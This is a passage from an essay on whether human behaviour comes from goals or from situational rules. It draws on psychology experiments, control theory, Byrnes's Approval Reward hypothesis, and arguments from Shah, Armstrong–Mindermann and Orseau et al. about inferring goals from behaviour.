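Leibo and colleagues argue from this that their theory is simpler. They assume only pattern completion, while rational-choice theorists have to assume both a mechanism that maximises and a utility function, which they fill in by hand for each case. But *p* contains everything a person has picked up from her culture, while the utility function in the earlier example of curry and soup contained only three numbers. So although pattern completion requires fewer mechanisms, we have to know far more before we can use it to predict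 what someone will eat.

Another difficulty is that the theory could match human behaviour very closely even if goals caused the behaviour in the first place. A culture includes a record of what people have done. If those people were pursuing goals, anything that completes the record accurately will reproduce that pursuit.

It is also unclear that the manager lacks a goal. If she would act differently once "keep everyone employed" replaced "maximise profits" in her mind, and would drop a method on learning that it no longer worked, then she has a goal, and pattern completion would be an account of how she has one. She would only be following rules if she kept doing what profit-seeking managers do even when she could see that it was losing money.

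Leibo and colleagues may not mind this. In the 2024 version, they write that they do not take their model to describe how humans "really are", and that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness. On this reading, they are offering a good way to summarise human behaviour, and goals could still be among its causes. The 2026 version sounds more like a claim about causes, since it links *p* to the neocortex and the store of memories to the hippocampus.

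### Carrying out adaptations

Leibo and colleagues leave open how people come to have minds that can absorb a culture. An older argument for rule-following starts with how natural selection shaped the mind. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so we might expect people to want descendants above all. Some evolutionary researchers in the 1980s wrote as if people did. Robin Dunbar, for instance, suggested that the variety of social systems within a species could come from applying a single deep rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances.

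Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replies that no one's head can contain a general rule to maximise reproduction. It would be like a chess program that contained only the instruction to win. Selection could instead build mechanisms that responded to particular features of past environments, such as a taste for sugar where sugar was a sign of good food. The taste persists whether or not it still helps anyone to reproduce. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* makes the same point about the taste for cheeseburgers. If taste adjusted to maximise reproduction, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious.

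*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives the clearest case of such a mechanism. Unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim grew up together in small groups from their earliest years and later had little sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that treats closeness in the first few years as a sign of kinship and dampens attraction. Among our ancestors, children who grew up side by side were usually related, so the mechanism prevented incest. In the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners, who presumably knew they were not siblings. The mechanism looks like a rule for situations, and it closely resembles a robot firing at a hologram.

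Industrial societies provide evidence on a larger scale. Symons notes that people in them typically have far fewer children than they could, and that most choose this consciously.

People do not seem to pursue reproduction in the way a chess program pursues checkmate. One could object that a chess program only executes instructions, and we still say it is trying to win. Perhaps carrying out adaptations is how people pursue reproduction. But a good chess program in a new position searches for moves that lead towards a win, whereas people who gained access to reliable contraception did not look for ways to have as many children as before. If men pursued descendants as the program pursues checkmate, we would also expect large numbers of them to volunteer as sperm donors.

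So reproduction is not people's goal, but the evidence for this often suggests that they have other goals. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, whom tobacco and cannabis had only recently reached. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get enough to smoke for the next twelve hours. Among the men, smokers tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. This is not how people would behave if their goal were to leave descendants. Yet a man who walks nine hours for a smoke seems to have some goal, as does a couple who use contraception for twenty years to have two children instead of eight.

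The proponents of the argument accept this. Symons describes people as assessors and planners, who imagine situations they desire or fear and think about how to reach or avoid them. Tooby and Cosmides say that some psychological structures contain goal-seeking parts, which regulate behaviour until the world matches a state they represent. Natural selection could easily have produced such parts. An inherited rule might even work by giving a person a goal, as when hunger makes someone look for food in a town she has never visited.

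### Copying steps that do nothing

People learn much of what they do from others, including things that would be hard to work out alone. Leibo and colleagues cite research on bow makers among the Hadza, a people of Tanzania who get most of their meat by hunting. The expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Yet the bows work very well. A maker who left out every step he didn't understand might end up with a bad bow, so it can be better to copy faithfully without asking why. People who learn this way acquire many situational rules. They may still care about the results, since a man can make his bow by rote and also want to kill an antelope with it.

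Experiments suggest that children copy actions even when they can see that the actions achieve nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward, and then got the reward out through an opening at the front. When the box was opaque and hid the barrier, both chimpanzees and children copied the poking. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped this step and went straight to the front, but the children still poked the stick into the top.

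Taken alone, this experiment might suggest that chimpanzees pursue goals while children follow procedures. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) tried to find out why children copy unnecessary actions. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot such actions by an adult, such as stroking a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. They then demonstrated useless steps on new objects. The children often copied these steps even under time pressure and after a direct warning to leave out anything silly.

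Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary, even when they can see how the object works. On this explanation, the experiment supports the rule view less than it seems to, because a child who wants the toy and mistakenly believes that poking the top helps to release it is acting for a goal. Davidson's analysis fits her, as it fits the comedian who studies *Garfield*.

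Other psychologists think that children copy to affiliate, that is, to be like the adult or get on with her. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011), in *Imitation in Young Children*, had preschoolers watch two adults open the same object, one with useless steps and one without. The children copied the useless steps mainly when the adult who had used them handed them the object. If they copied because they misunderstood how the object works, it should not have mattered who handed it over. But a child who is eager to please should also obey an adult who tells her to leave out the silly parts, so this view has trouble explaining why children kept copying after Lyons and colleagues gave them that warning. Affiliation is also a goal, though a social one that has little to do with the object.

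The evidence that best fits the rule view comes from *Over-Imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative* (Kenward, 2012). Children of three and five watched a demonstration together with a puppet. When the puppet then left out the unnecessary step, most of the children protested, even after it had succeeded without that step. They had seen that the step was unnecessary, and the puppet's behaviour did not threaten their own friendship with the adult. They seem to have learned that this is how one does it. The same child could still have all three motives at once, and copying with a purpose looks just like copying without one, so copying the unnecessary step is weak evidence that a child has no goal.

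### Writing a norm as a preference

A rational-choice theorist can explain Tom's wedding present without any logic of appropriateness. Suppose that every pound by which his gift misses the customary £50, in either direction, causes him as much discomfort as losing £2. If he gives *g* pounds, his total loss in pounds, counting the gift itself, is *g* + 2 × |50 − *g*|. That is £100 if he gives nothing, £70 if he gives £30, £50 if he gives £50, and £80 if he gives £60. Tom therefore loses least by following the custom exactly.

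Leibo and colleagues object that the theorist has put in both the £50 and the £2 by hand. This is fair if the numbers are used only to describe the gift they were chosen to fit, but they can also be used to predict what Tom will do in other situations. If Tom is abroad and his bank charges £1.50 for each pound he sends, sending £50 costs him £125, while the discomfort of sending nothing is still equivalent to losing only £100, so we would expect him to send nothing. If his discomfort comes from what colleagues will think, we would also expect him to give less when the collection is anonymous.

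If Tom gives the same £50 in an anonymous envelope, the theorist can still explain the gift with a utility function by saying that Tom himself dislikes doing the wrong thing. But the utility function then contains the rule, and it is hard to tell a man who prefers to do whatever is appropriate from one who simply does it.

Defenders of pattern completion can also explain apparent counterexamples. If Tom refuses to pay the bank's charge, they can answer that he has learned that sensible people don't pay such charges. A definition from Leibo and colleagues is a starting point for working out what would count against the theory. They call a person *convention-sensitive* if, the more of her memories of people doing one thing were replaced with memories of people doing another, the more likely she would be to do the other. Experimenters can't edit memories, but they can approximate this by controlling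 what newcomers see.

Experimenters would have to separate the effect of precedent from the effect of results, because newcomers who copy others may be treating their behaviour as evidence about what works. Suppose newcomers to a workshop see everyone use one method, then learn for themselves that it has stopped working, and have no precedent for what to do next. If they keep using it, or borrow a method from a similar-looking job even though it plainly won't help, this supports pattern completion. If people from quite different backgrounds regularly find the same new method, and the best explanation is that it works, this counts against the theory.

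Even then, a defender could say that all these people had learned the pattern "when something fails, find what works". To rule this out, researchers have to fix the contents of *p* beforehand. Leibo and colleagues regard a language model trained on a large body of a culture's writing as a good stand-in for *p* wherever personal memories do not matter. Researchers could therefore train a model only on text from before some large change in circumstances and use it to predict what people did afterwards. If people achieved their ends much more often than the model predicted, and by means it had rated unlikely, this form of pattern completion would have failed, and goals would be an obvious candidate for what was missing. Accurate predictions would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned from the text how people pursue goals.

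## Theories that combine goals and rules

Several theories allow for both goals and situational rules, but differ on which depends on the other. Suppose Ruth does an old exam paper every morning after breakfast. She no longer thinks about medicine when she sits down, so the habit looks like a situational rule. But she started it to get into medical school, and she would presumably stop if the schools dropped the exam.

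### Goals that people compress

Keeping a goal in mind takes effort. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people who repeatedly pursue similar goals save effort by reducing them to a simple rule for recognising success. In their example, a chess novice might first hold a particular winning position in mind, then replace it with the rule "control the center squares", and finally apply that rule without thinking about it.

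They tested the idea with an online game for Berkeley students. In each block, players saw six pictures twelve times each and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, the right key earned a "+1". In others, it produced an abstract image that the game had labelled "goal" at the start of the trial, and a wrong key produced an image labelled "nongoal". Players had no earlier reason to want any of these images.

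In the first experiment, blocks used between one and four pairs of goal and nongoal images, but only one pair mattered on any trial. The 54 players in the analysis learned best when they played for points, and they learned steadily less well as the number of goal images rose. They picked out the goal image about equally well in every block, but keeping track of several goals made it harder to learn how to reach them.

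Players might simply have mixed up the images when there were more of them, so the second experiment kept the number of goals the same and varied how easily players could summarise them. The images were figures that differed in shape, colour and filling. In "compressible" blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, for example if all the filled figures were goals. In "incompressible" blocks, players needed all three features. The goals might be a filled purple triangle, a filled yellow square, an empty purple square and an empty yellow triangle, and a rule for these is hardly easier to remember than the list. The 51 players learned significantly better in the compressible blocks, although nobody had told them to look for a rule. In a further experiment, showing the same goal images more often did not help by itself.

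The rule "filled figures are good" doesn't tell a player which key to press. It simplifies the goal, and the player still has to find out how to achieve it, so on this theory the goal comes first. (The computer models that Molinaro and Collins fitted to the players' choices also included a habit-like component, which strengthened a key press each time a player made it, whatever the result.)

But a simplified goal can diverge from the original one. Molinaro and Collins connect their results to "value capture", in which people drift towards a simple measure at the expense of the richer value it was supposed to represent. If Ruth simplifies "become a doctor" to "get a high score on practice papers", and the exam then changes, she may look for new ways to raise a score that no longer matters. She would be flexible about means, as someone with a goal should be, but she would be pursuing the wrong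 goal. The experiments did not test for such errors. The game also assigned players simple goals, so the results may not apply to ambitions that people choose for themselves and keep for years.

### Rules that people adopt on purpose

Ruth could also have started her routine by telling herself, "If I have finished breakfast, then I will start an old paper." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such an if-then plan an *implementation intention*. It has the form of a situational rule, but the person adopts it to reach a goal.

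People need such help because they often fail to do what they intend. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people act on their intentions about half the time. The gap comes mainly from people who intend to change their behaviour and then don't. Some of them forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention.

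To test whether intentions cause behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and then compared their behaviour with a control group's. The treatments raised intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intentions, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

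The experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, which is about what the correlation between the two would predict. Across 422 studies, intentions had a correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour. If that correlation were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, behaviour should have risen by about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations. Sheeran and Webb warn that such a correlation doesn't tell us how much behaviour will change when intentions do, and the match may be partly luck, since the treatments could also have affected behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do the thing. But the experiments do count against the view that intentions only reflect what people were going to do anyway.

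If-then plans help people act on their intentions. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal attainment by *d* = 0.65. An update, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether researchers looked at thoughts, feelings or behaviour. The effects were larger when the plan actually had an if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to pursue the goal.

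These plans seem to work by making people quicker to notice the cue and by tying a response to it. Sheeran and Webb cite brain studies in which if-then plans were "cue-driven", much like habits, whereas ordinary intentions required deliberate control. So Ruth can adopt a rule to serve her goal, and then respond to the cue with less deliberate control.

The finding about motivation suggests that the rule still depends on the goal, since a purely situational rule should work just as well for someone who hardly cares about the result. The comparison is not decisive, because motivated people may also take more care over their plans. A better test would be what Ruth does if a medical school admits her without an exam. The next morning, the end of breakfast may still prompt her to reach for a paper. She should put it down again if the plan is only a tool, but if she is still doing papers at Christmas,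 the plan has become a habit.

With practice, a person's behaviour may come to depend on a rule rather than a goal. According to Sheeran and Webb, people's intentions become more stable and predict their behaviour better as they gain experience of an activity, but beyond some point the activity becomes automatic and their intentions predict it less well.

Some intentions last. According to Sheeran and Webb, the best predictor of whether people will act on an intention is its stability over time, and stability made a difference even in a study that measured intentions and behaviour six years apart. This fits Bratman's view of plans as commitments that people do not keep reconsidering, though an intention could also stay stable because the person's setting does.

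### Planning as one more rule

Some writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum think that a rule also led Ruth to make her plan, because people plan when the context calls for it. Ruth makes a timetable because she has an exam coming up and people with exams make timetables. She may care as much about her friendships and her sleep but never make a plan for either, because nobody she knows does.

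This makes the rule primary, and it explains why planning is so patchy. Plenty of people will plan a fortnight's holiday down to the restaurants and not give an hour to planning their retirement. Defenders of the view add that strong desires do not automatically produce long-term plans, since most drug addicts, for example, have no long-term plan for getting drugs. (The Efe who walked nine hours for their tobacco at least planned for the day.)

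*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, tries to explain how dispositions could become tied to contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reward. Suppose Tom tells a joke and his friend smiles. Tom's brain registers the smile as a reward and identifies which thoughts led to it, such as deciding to meet his friend or to tell the joke. It then strengthens those thoughts and extends them to similar occasions. After enough evenings like this, Tom has a friendship shard, which influences his decisions when he is with his friend or thinks of him.

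Whether this shard is a goal or a bundle of rules depends on what the brain has strengthened. If Tom has only learned to tell jokes when his friend is there, he will go on telling them aloud after his friend goes deaf. If he has come to want his friend to be happy, he will write the jokes down or find something else that his friend enjoys. The theory allows for both, so it doesn't settle whether people have goals.

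The same is true of planning. A satnav plans a route only when someone switches it on, but it then searches for a way to the destination and can find another if a bridge closes. Likewise, Ruth may need an exam season to start her planning, but still choose each step because she thinks it will get her into medical school. Her planning is entirely rule-following only if the steps are also familiar ones, copied from a plan she has seen other people make.

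Still, if a goal affects what people do only in the setting that activates it, it is not a lasting goal. To see whether Ruth has a lasting goal, we would have to watch her in places where nobody plans a career. Suppose she meets a student from a Hungarian medical school at a party. If she asks how he got in, her goal is affecting what she does there too.

### Working for imagined approval

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, asks in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* why people pursue their goals less ruthlessly than the ideal agents of theory. He grants that people make long-term plans, and asks what makes them take the first step. He finds the existing answers, including shard theory, unsatisfying. His own answer is a brain signal he calls *Approval Reward*. If Ruth's aunt pays attention to her and seems pleased, Ruth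 feels good. The signal also comes to fire when the aunt is absent and Ruth only imagines what her aunt would think. Byrnes believes it probably fires thousands of times a day in most people.

One of Byrnes's examples, which resembles Ruth, is an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years and takes a chemistry class now. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent repeats whatever has led to reward, and a discount factor makes distant rewards count for less. If a reward loses only 1% of its value per day, after fifteen years it is worth 0.99⁵⁴⁷⁵ of the original, or about a trillionth of a trillionth. The discount factor would have to be implausibly close to one to make the chemistry class worthwhile. But Byrnes thinks discounting is beside the point, because the 18-year-old has never become a doctor and so has never had that reward to learn from. Something must motivate her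 today, and he claims it is almost always the thought of what people she admires would think of her.

Byrnes says the same about someone who saves money to buy a car in three months. He thinks she enjoys saving from the first day, though we might describe it as doing something unpleasant now for a later benefit. She is proud of her plan, and she probably tells her friends how it is going, or at least imagines telling them. This pleasure outweighs the unpleasantness of going without.

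If this is right, we would expect people to rarely begin a long plan whose first step nobody admires, and to be suspicious of anyone who does. Byrnes mentions earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate the money. He says people who hear of it usually assume that the donor is lying and wants the job for its perks and status. He adds that it became more common in the past decade, probably because a community now admires it. A believer in lasting goals could reply that the community also told people about the idea and showed them that it was feasible.

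The hypothesis also offers an explanation of why most of us think it normal, and often good, that our goals change over the years. This needs explaining because people have a reason to guard their goals against change. Someone who wants to cure cancer, for example, will stop working on it if she stops wanting it. According to Byrnes, the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds. If they would be impressed by someone who grows and changes her mind, we want to be like that too. He allows that some forces work against change. For instance, what we value affects whom we admire, which mildly locks in our values.

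Some apparent changes of goal may need no such explanation, because only the means have changed. A better test is an ambition that someone holds for its own sake but her friends would be glad to see her lose, such as wanting to be richer than her brother. If she is happy to let it fade, Byrnes can explain why. If she defends it by avoiding friends who might talk her out of it, she is behaving more like the cancer researcher.

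Ruth, lying in bed, wished she felt like studying. Lewis would take this wish as a sign of what she values, but on Byrnes's view of endorsed desires, it would mostly be a sign of whom she wants to impress. A reader of Byrnes's post reported that after replacing the imagined audience with a fictional character they chose, they felt proud of selfish acts, and that they had almost never felt such pride before. This is one person's introspection, but if it is typical, what people value on reflection could change with the audience they have in mind.

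All this is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes traces the signal to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, whose role is also hypothetical, and he supports it mostly with everyday examples. Research on intentions offers mixed, indirect evidence. Sheeran and Webb report that monitoring people's progress changes their behaviour more when the progress is public, as in group weighing sessions, which we would expect if approval motivates them. However, intentions based on people's own beliefs about the outcome predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. People are also less likely to carry out an intention that is part of who they want to be if others have noticed it, apparently because they already feel like that kind of person. For example, Ruth may do fewer papers if her friends start calling her "doctor" in October. Byrnes could say that she already has the approval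 she wanted, but he also thinks that telling friends about a savings plan helps the saver keep going, so he would need to explain when approval helps people carry out a plan and when it makes them less likely to do so.

A more direct test would look at plans that nobody would admire. Suppose a woman's friends and family all think highly of her marriage, and she secretly puts aside £50 a month so that she can leave it. If people begin and keep up such plans as often as equally useful plans that their friends would applaud, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers would have to ask in advance whose opinion matters to each person and what those people would think of the plan. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could always find an admirer afterwards, such as the heroine of a novel or the woman's own future self. The plans would also have to be unlikely to be discovered,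 because people with ordinary goals might avoid a plan that could lose them their friends. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have little or none of this kind of reward, so whether anyone would admire a plan should matter much less to them.

### Do these theories make different predictions?

Ruth can have a goal even if the approval hypothesis is true. Imagined approval may get her to the desk, while her beliefs about medical schools determine what she does there. Whether they do depends on what would impress her imagined audience. If only real progress would impress her aunt, Ruth has to work out what counts as progress, and she will behave much like someone who wants to be a doctor for its own sake. But she can stop at highlighting her textbooks if a desk covered in them would impress her aunt just as much.

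The theories predict different behaviour if an email in March tells Ruth that an interview will replace the exam. If she has compressed her goal into a practice score, she may keep trying to improve the score for a while, perhaps with a new method. If her morning papers are an if-then plan that serves her goal of pursuing medicine, she may start one out of habit, but she should soon make a new plan for the interview. If she plans only when the setting calls for it, she should make no new plan until a teacher holds a meeting about interviews or her classmates start practising. If imagined approval drives her, her response should depend largely on whether the people she admires would respect someone who rehearses interview answers.

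Most of these predictions are compatible. Ruth might compress her goals, use if-then plans, need a teacher to get her planning, and feel good when she thinks of her aunt. The theories conflict only over which of these she could do without. To test this, we could remove the teacher, the classmates and the admiring aunt, and leave her with the email and a place at medical school that she can still win. If she still prepares for the interview in ways she has not seen anyone use, then calling her planning "one more situational rule" is only another way of saying that she is pursuing a goal. If she stops preparing, she had the goal only with other people's help.

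## What behaviour could show in principle

If Ruth has no teacher, classmates or admiring aunt to help her and still finds her own way to prepare for the interview, she passes a test much older than the theories discussed so far. William James described it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James says that the filings' path is fixed and accidents determine whether they reach the end, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary indefinitely.

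James makes the same point with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles that rise through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although they would only have to sink a little to escape. A frog swims up, hits the glass, and explores until it finds its way out under the rim. James takes pursuing a future end and choosing means to it as his criterion for the presence of a mind.

However, frogs can pass the test with little or no brain. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off, and if someone amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere mechanism would do this, since a shotgun's right trigger doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Goltz found that frogs often still escaped from under the glass after he removed their cerebral hemispheres. James reports these arguments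 without deciding whether they succeed. A second reflex that starts when the first one fails to remove the acid would explain the switch to the left foot just as well.

Getting round a single obstacle is therefore weak evidence of a goal. When Romeo climbs a garden wall to reach Juliet, he might only be following a rule such as "if in love, climb garden walls". The evidence is stronger if he also gets past a locked gate, a hostile cousin and a sentence of banishment, because a rule-follower would need a different rule for each.

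### Disturbing what someone keeps constant

James could use his test because he already knew what Romeo wanted. William Powers, a control engineer, developed a method for finding out what someone wants. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Powers worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, and wanted to explain how people reliably open a jar or sip beer when conditions are unpredictable. He proposed that people act to control what they perceive. *The Study of Living Control Systems* reproduces the loop from his 1973 work. A person perceives a variable and compares the perception with a reference value. The difference between the two drives an action that changes the variable, which outside disturbances also change.

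To apply Powers's test, we guess which variable someone is controlling, then do something that would change it if she didn't respond. We keep the guess if her actions cancel most of the effect, and guess again if the variable changes as much as we would expect without her response.

Suppose Anna uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer keeps pushing the cursor left and right. The cursor's distance from the mark is *m* + *d*, where *m* is the effect of her mouse and *d* that of the computer. To hold it at zero, she must make *m* equal −*d*. If *m* and *d* each had a standard deviation of 4 cm and were unrelated, the cursor's position would have a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 cm. If the actual figure is half a centimetre, she must be cancelling the pushes. An observer who watched only her hand would see erratic movements and might never guess that she was keeping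 the cursor on the mark.

The guess can also be nearly right. Anna might be controlling the distance between cursor and mark on the screen, or the angle between them as she sees it. To find out, we could move her chair back, so that the same distance makes a smaller angle. If she then tolerates larger gaps on the screen, she is probably controlling the angle.

The test also picks out things that nobody wants. The Psychologist describes a sugary meal as a disturbance to blood glucose, which the body brings back down, but most people have never thought about their glucose level. A thermostat also passes the test.

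A harder case is the distance people keep from strangers, which Leibo and colleagues gave as an example of an implicit norm. If a stranger steps closer to Tom, he steps back, and if there is a wall behind him, he edges sideways. He keeps the distance constant by different means, so he passes Powers's test, but he does this only with strangers, because his culture taught him to. So some situational rules contain a small goal, and Powers's test can detect it without showing that Tom has any goal that lasts beyond the party.

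### Two buttons and a distraction

Scott Alexander, who invented the blue-minimizing robot, has suggested three tests for telling a real preference from an urge. Suppose he is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. He says that if there were no cookie there, but a red button would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would readily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, even though he would then eat fewer. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he would not be upset when he remembered. Alexander concludes that no part of his brain is trying to bring about a world in which cookies get eaten.

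Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, gives the opposite answers. He would press a button that made him an astronaut but avoid one that removed his desire to be one, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the application deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry later. Alexander says goals like this behave to some degree as genuine preferences.

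The red button is not quite a fair test in the cookie case, because it sends the cookie straight to the stomach, and someone whose goal was to taste it would have no reason to press. If the button put the cookie on his tongue, a hungry dieter might well be tempted. Likewise, a mountaineer may turn down a helicopter ride to the summit because her goal is to climb there. We therefore have to say exactly what the person is supposed to want before we run the test, or we will mistake a goal for an urge. With the goal correctly described, the button is a good test, because nobody has a habit of pressing buttons to get into space.

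The removal button is a less reliable test. If Timmy's goal is to be an astronaut, losing the desire would be a setback, like losing a leg. But as Byrnes points out, most people think it normal, and often good, that their goals change. Suppose Timmy discovers the guitar at thirteen and never thinks about rockets again. He did nothing at eight to prevent this, and he isn't sorry about it now. Yet if he spent two years learning the names of Saturn's moons, it would be odd to conclude that he never had the goal.

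People may want to get rid of a goal even while they are pursuing it. A man may spend months contriving to run into a woman who will never love him. He gets round obstacles as well as Romeo does, but he might be glad to press the green button. Someone who has learned never to give up on her dreams may refuse to press it, even though she has done nothing about her dream for ten years. The button seems to show whether people endorse a desire, given everything else they care about, rather than whether the desire guides what they do.

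If someone avoids friends who might talk them out of a goal, that is better evidence that they are attached to it. But a person may have a goal without protecting it in this way. A novice may have the goal of becoming a monk for as long as he wants to be one, even if he sees his old friends every week and says he will leave the monastery if he stops wanting it.

Being upset later is also ambiguous. Tom may feel terrible about forgetting a colleague's birthday simply because one is supposed to remember it. And someone could pursue a goal for years without getting upset about losses she can't undo. Few of us will ever face Alexander's buttons, so we have only people's guesses about what they would do, which are themselves a kind of stated value.

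### Why any behaviour maximises something

Even if we could observe everything a person would do in every possible situation, we couldn't learn her goals just by finding a utility function that she maximises, because some such function exists for any behaviour.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah takes the trick of giving each actual act a utility of one and every alternative zero, and applies it to an agent's entire *policy*, meaning what it would do after any possible history. If *h* is the history so far and *a* an action, the utility function is:

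*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would choose *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximises *U* perfectly, even if it is a robot that only twitches, or one that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about utility functions doesn't rule this out. Most of its axioms are about gambles. If we see only choices between definite histories, the axioms require only transitive preferences, and we can construct those by ranking whatever the agent chose at the top.

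The claim that someone maximises utility excludes no behaviour if utility can depend on histories, and not just on snapshots of the world at a given time. Suppose a man rides a circular tram line all day, from the market to the station, then to the park and back to the market. If every ride shows that he prefers the next stop to the last one, no ranking of the stops can explain his day. But we can easily explain it with a preference about histories, which is that he likes riding on trams. We have to allow such preferences because, as Shah notes, snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in. For example, parents who want to watch their daughter grow up don't just care about having an adult daughter at the end.

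Shah adds that even an intelligent agent need not have goals. It might contain a part that predicts the future accurately but doesn't affect what the agent does, like the clever side module in Alexander's robot. But he expects an agent that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since such a function has to be fairly simple. This suggests looking for simple goals. "She wants to be a doctor" is short, whereas writing out *U* for Ruth would take as long as describing everything she would ever do.

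### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough either. They consider machines that would learn what people want by watching them. Since people make mistakes, such a machine has to infer both a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

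Suppose Dan eats salad for lunch and biscuits at midnight. We would probably say that he wants to lose weight and that his willpower fails at night. We could also say that he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment and is perfectly rational, that he wants nothing and this is just how he behaves, or that he wants to do the opposite of everything he does and always picks the worst option. Each of these descriptions fits everything Dan does and everything he would do in any other situation, so watching him in more situations can't help us choose between them.

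A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out contrived descriptions of Dan, such as one in which he always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can compute Dan's policy from the simplest pair of wants and planner that fits him, by applying the planner to the wants. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a description of a Dan who wants whatever he does, a Dan who wants nothing, or a Dan who always picks the worst option. In any reasonable programming language, all three descriptions are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one possible.

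Reversing a sensible description is even simpler. If Dan's behaviour fits the description that he wants to lose weight and plans badly at night, it also fits the description that he wants to gain weight and plans for the opposite of whatever he wants. The second description only adds two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planning, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Dan wants to be thinner or fatter.

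Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify each of Dan's biases in detail. For example, people who have just looked at the last digits of their social security number let those digits affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but they don't rule out a short one.

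The result weakens the hope of inferring which goals people have from their behaviour more than it weakens the claim that they have goals. Suppose Ruth keeps finding new ways into medical school. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may well include a search for ways into medical school. If we say that she "wants nothing" and merely follows this program, the program still includes the search, and we have only stopped calling its target a goal. But to help Dan, we need to know whether he is failing to lose weight or failing to gain it, and the result casts doubt on whether we can infer that from his behaviour.

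In practice, most of us agree about Dan. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that this is because people share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. On their account, these *normative assumptions* go beyond simplicity, and people don't learn them from observation. If they are right, we rely on a theory of human goals whenever we interpret behaviour. We can use behaviour to test claims about someone's goals, but only once we specify what kinds of mistakes we expect.

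### Comparing a goal with a list of rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make such assumptions explicit and apply Bayes' rule. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They start with a probability of one half for each, then compare how well each kind of description predicts what the system does.

One test of this uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device, which follows rules, or an agent, which has a goal. A device can respond only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴ possible sets of rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons (red, green, blue or magenta)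 and takes the best step towards it most of the time.

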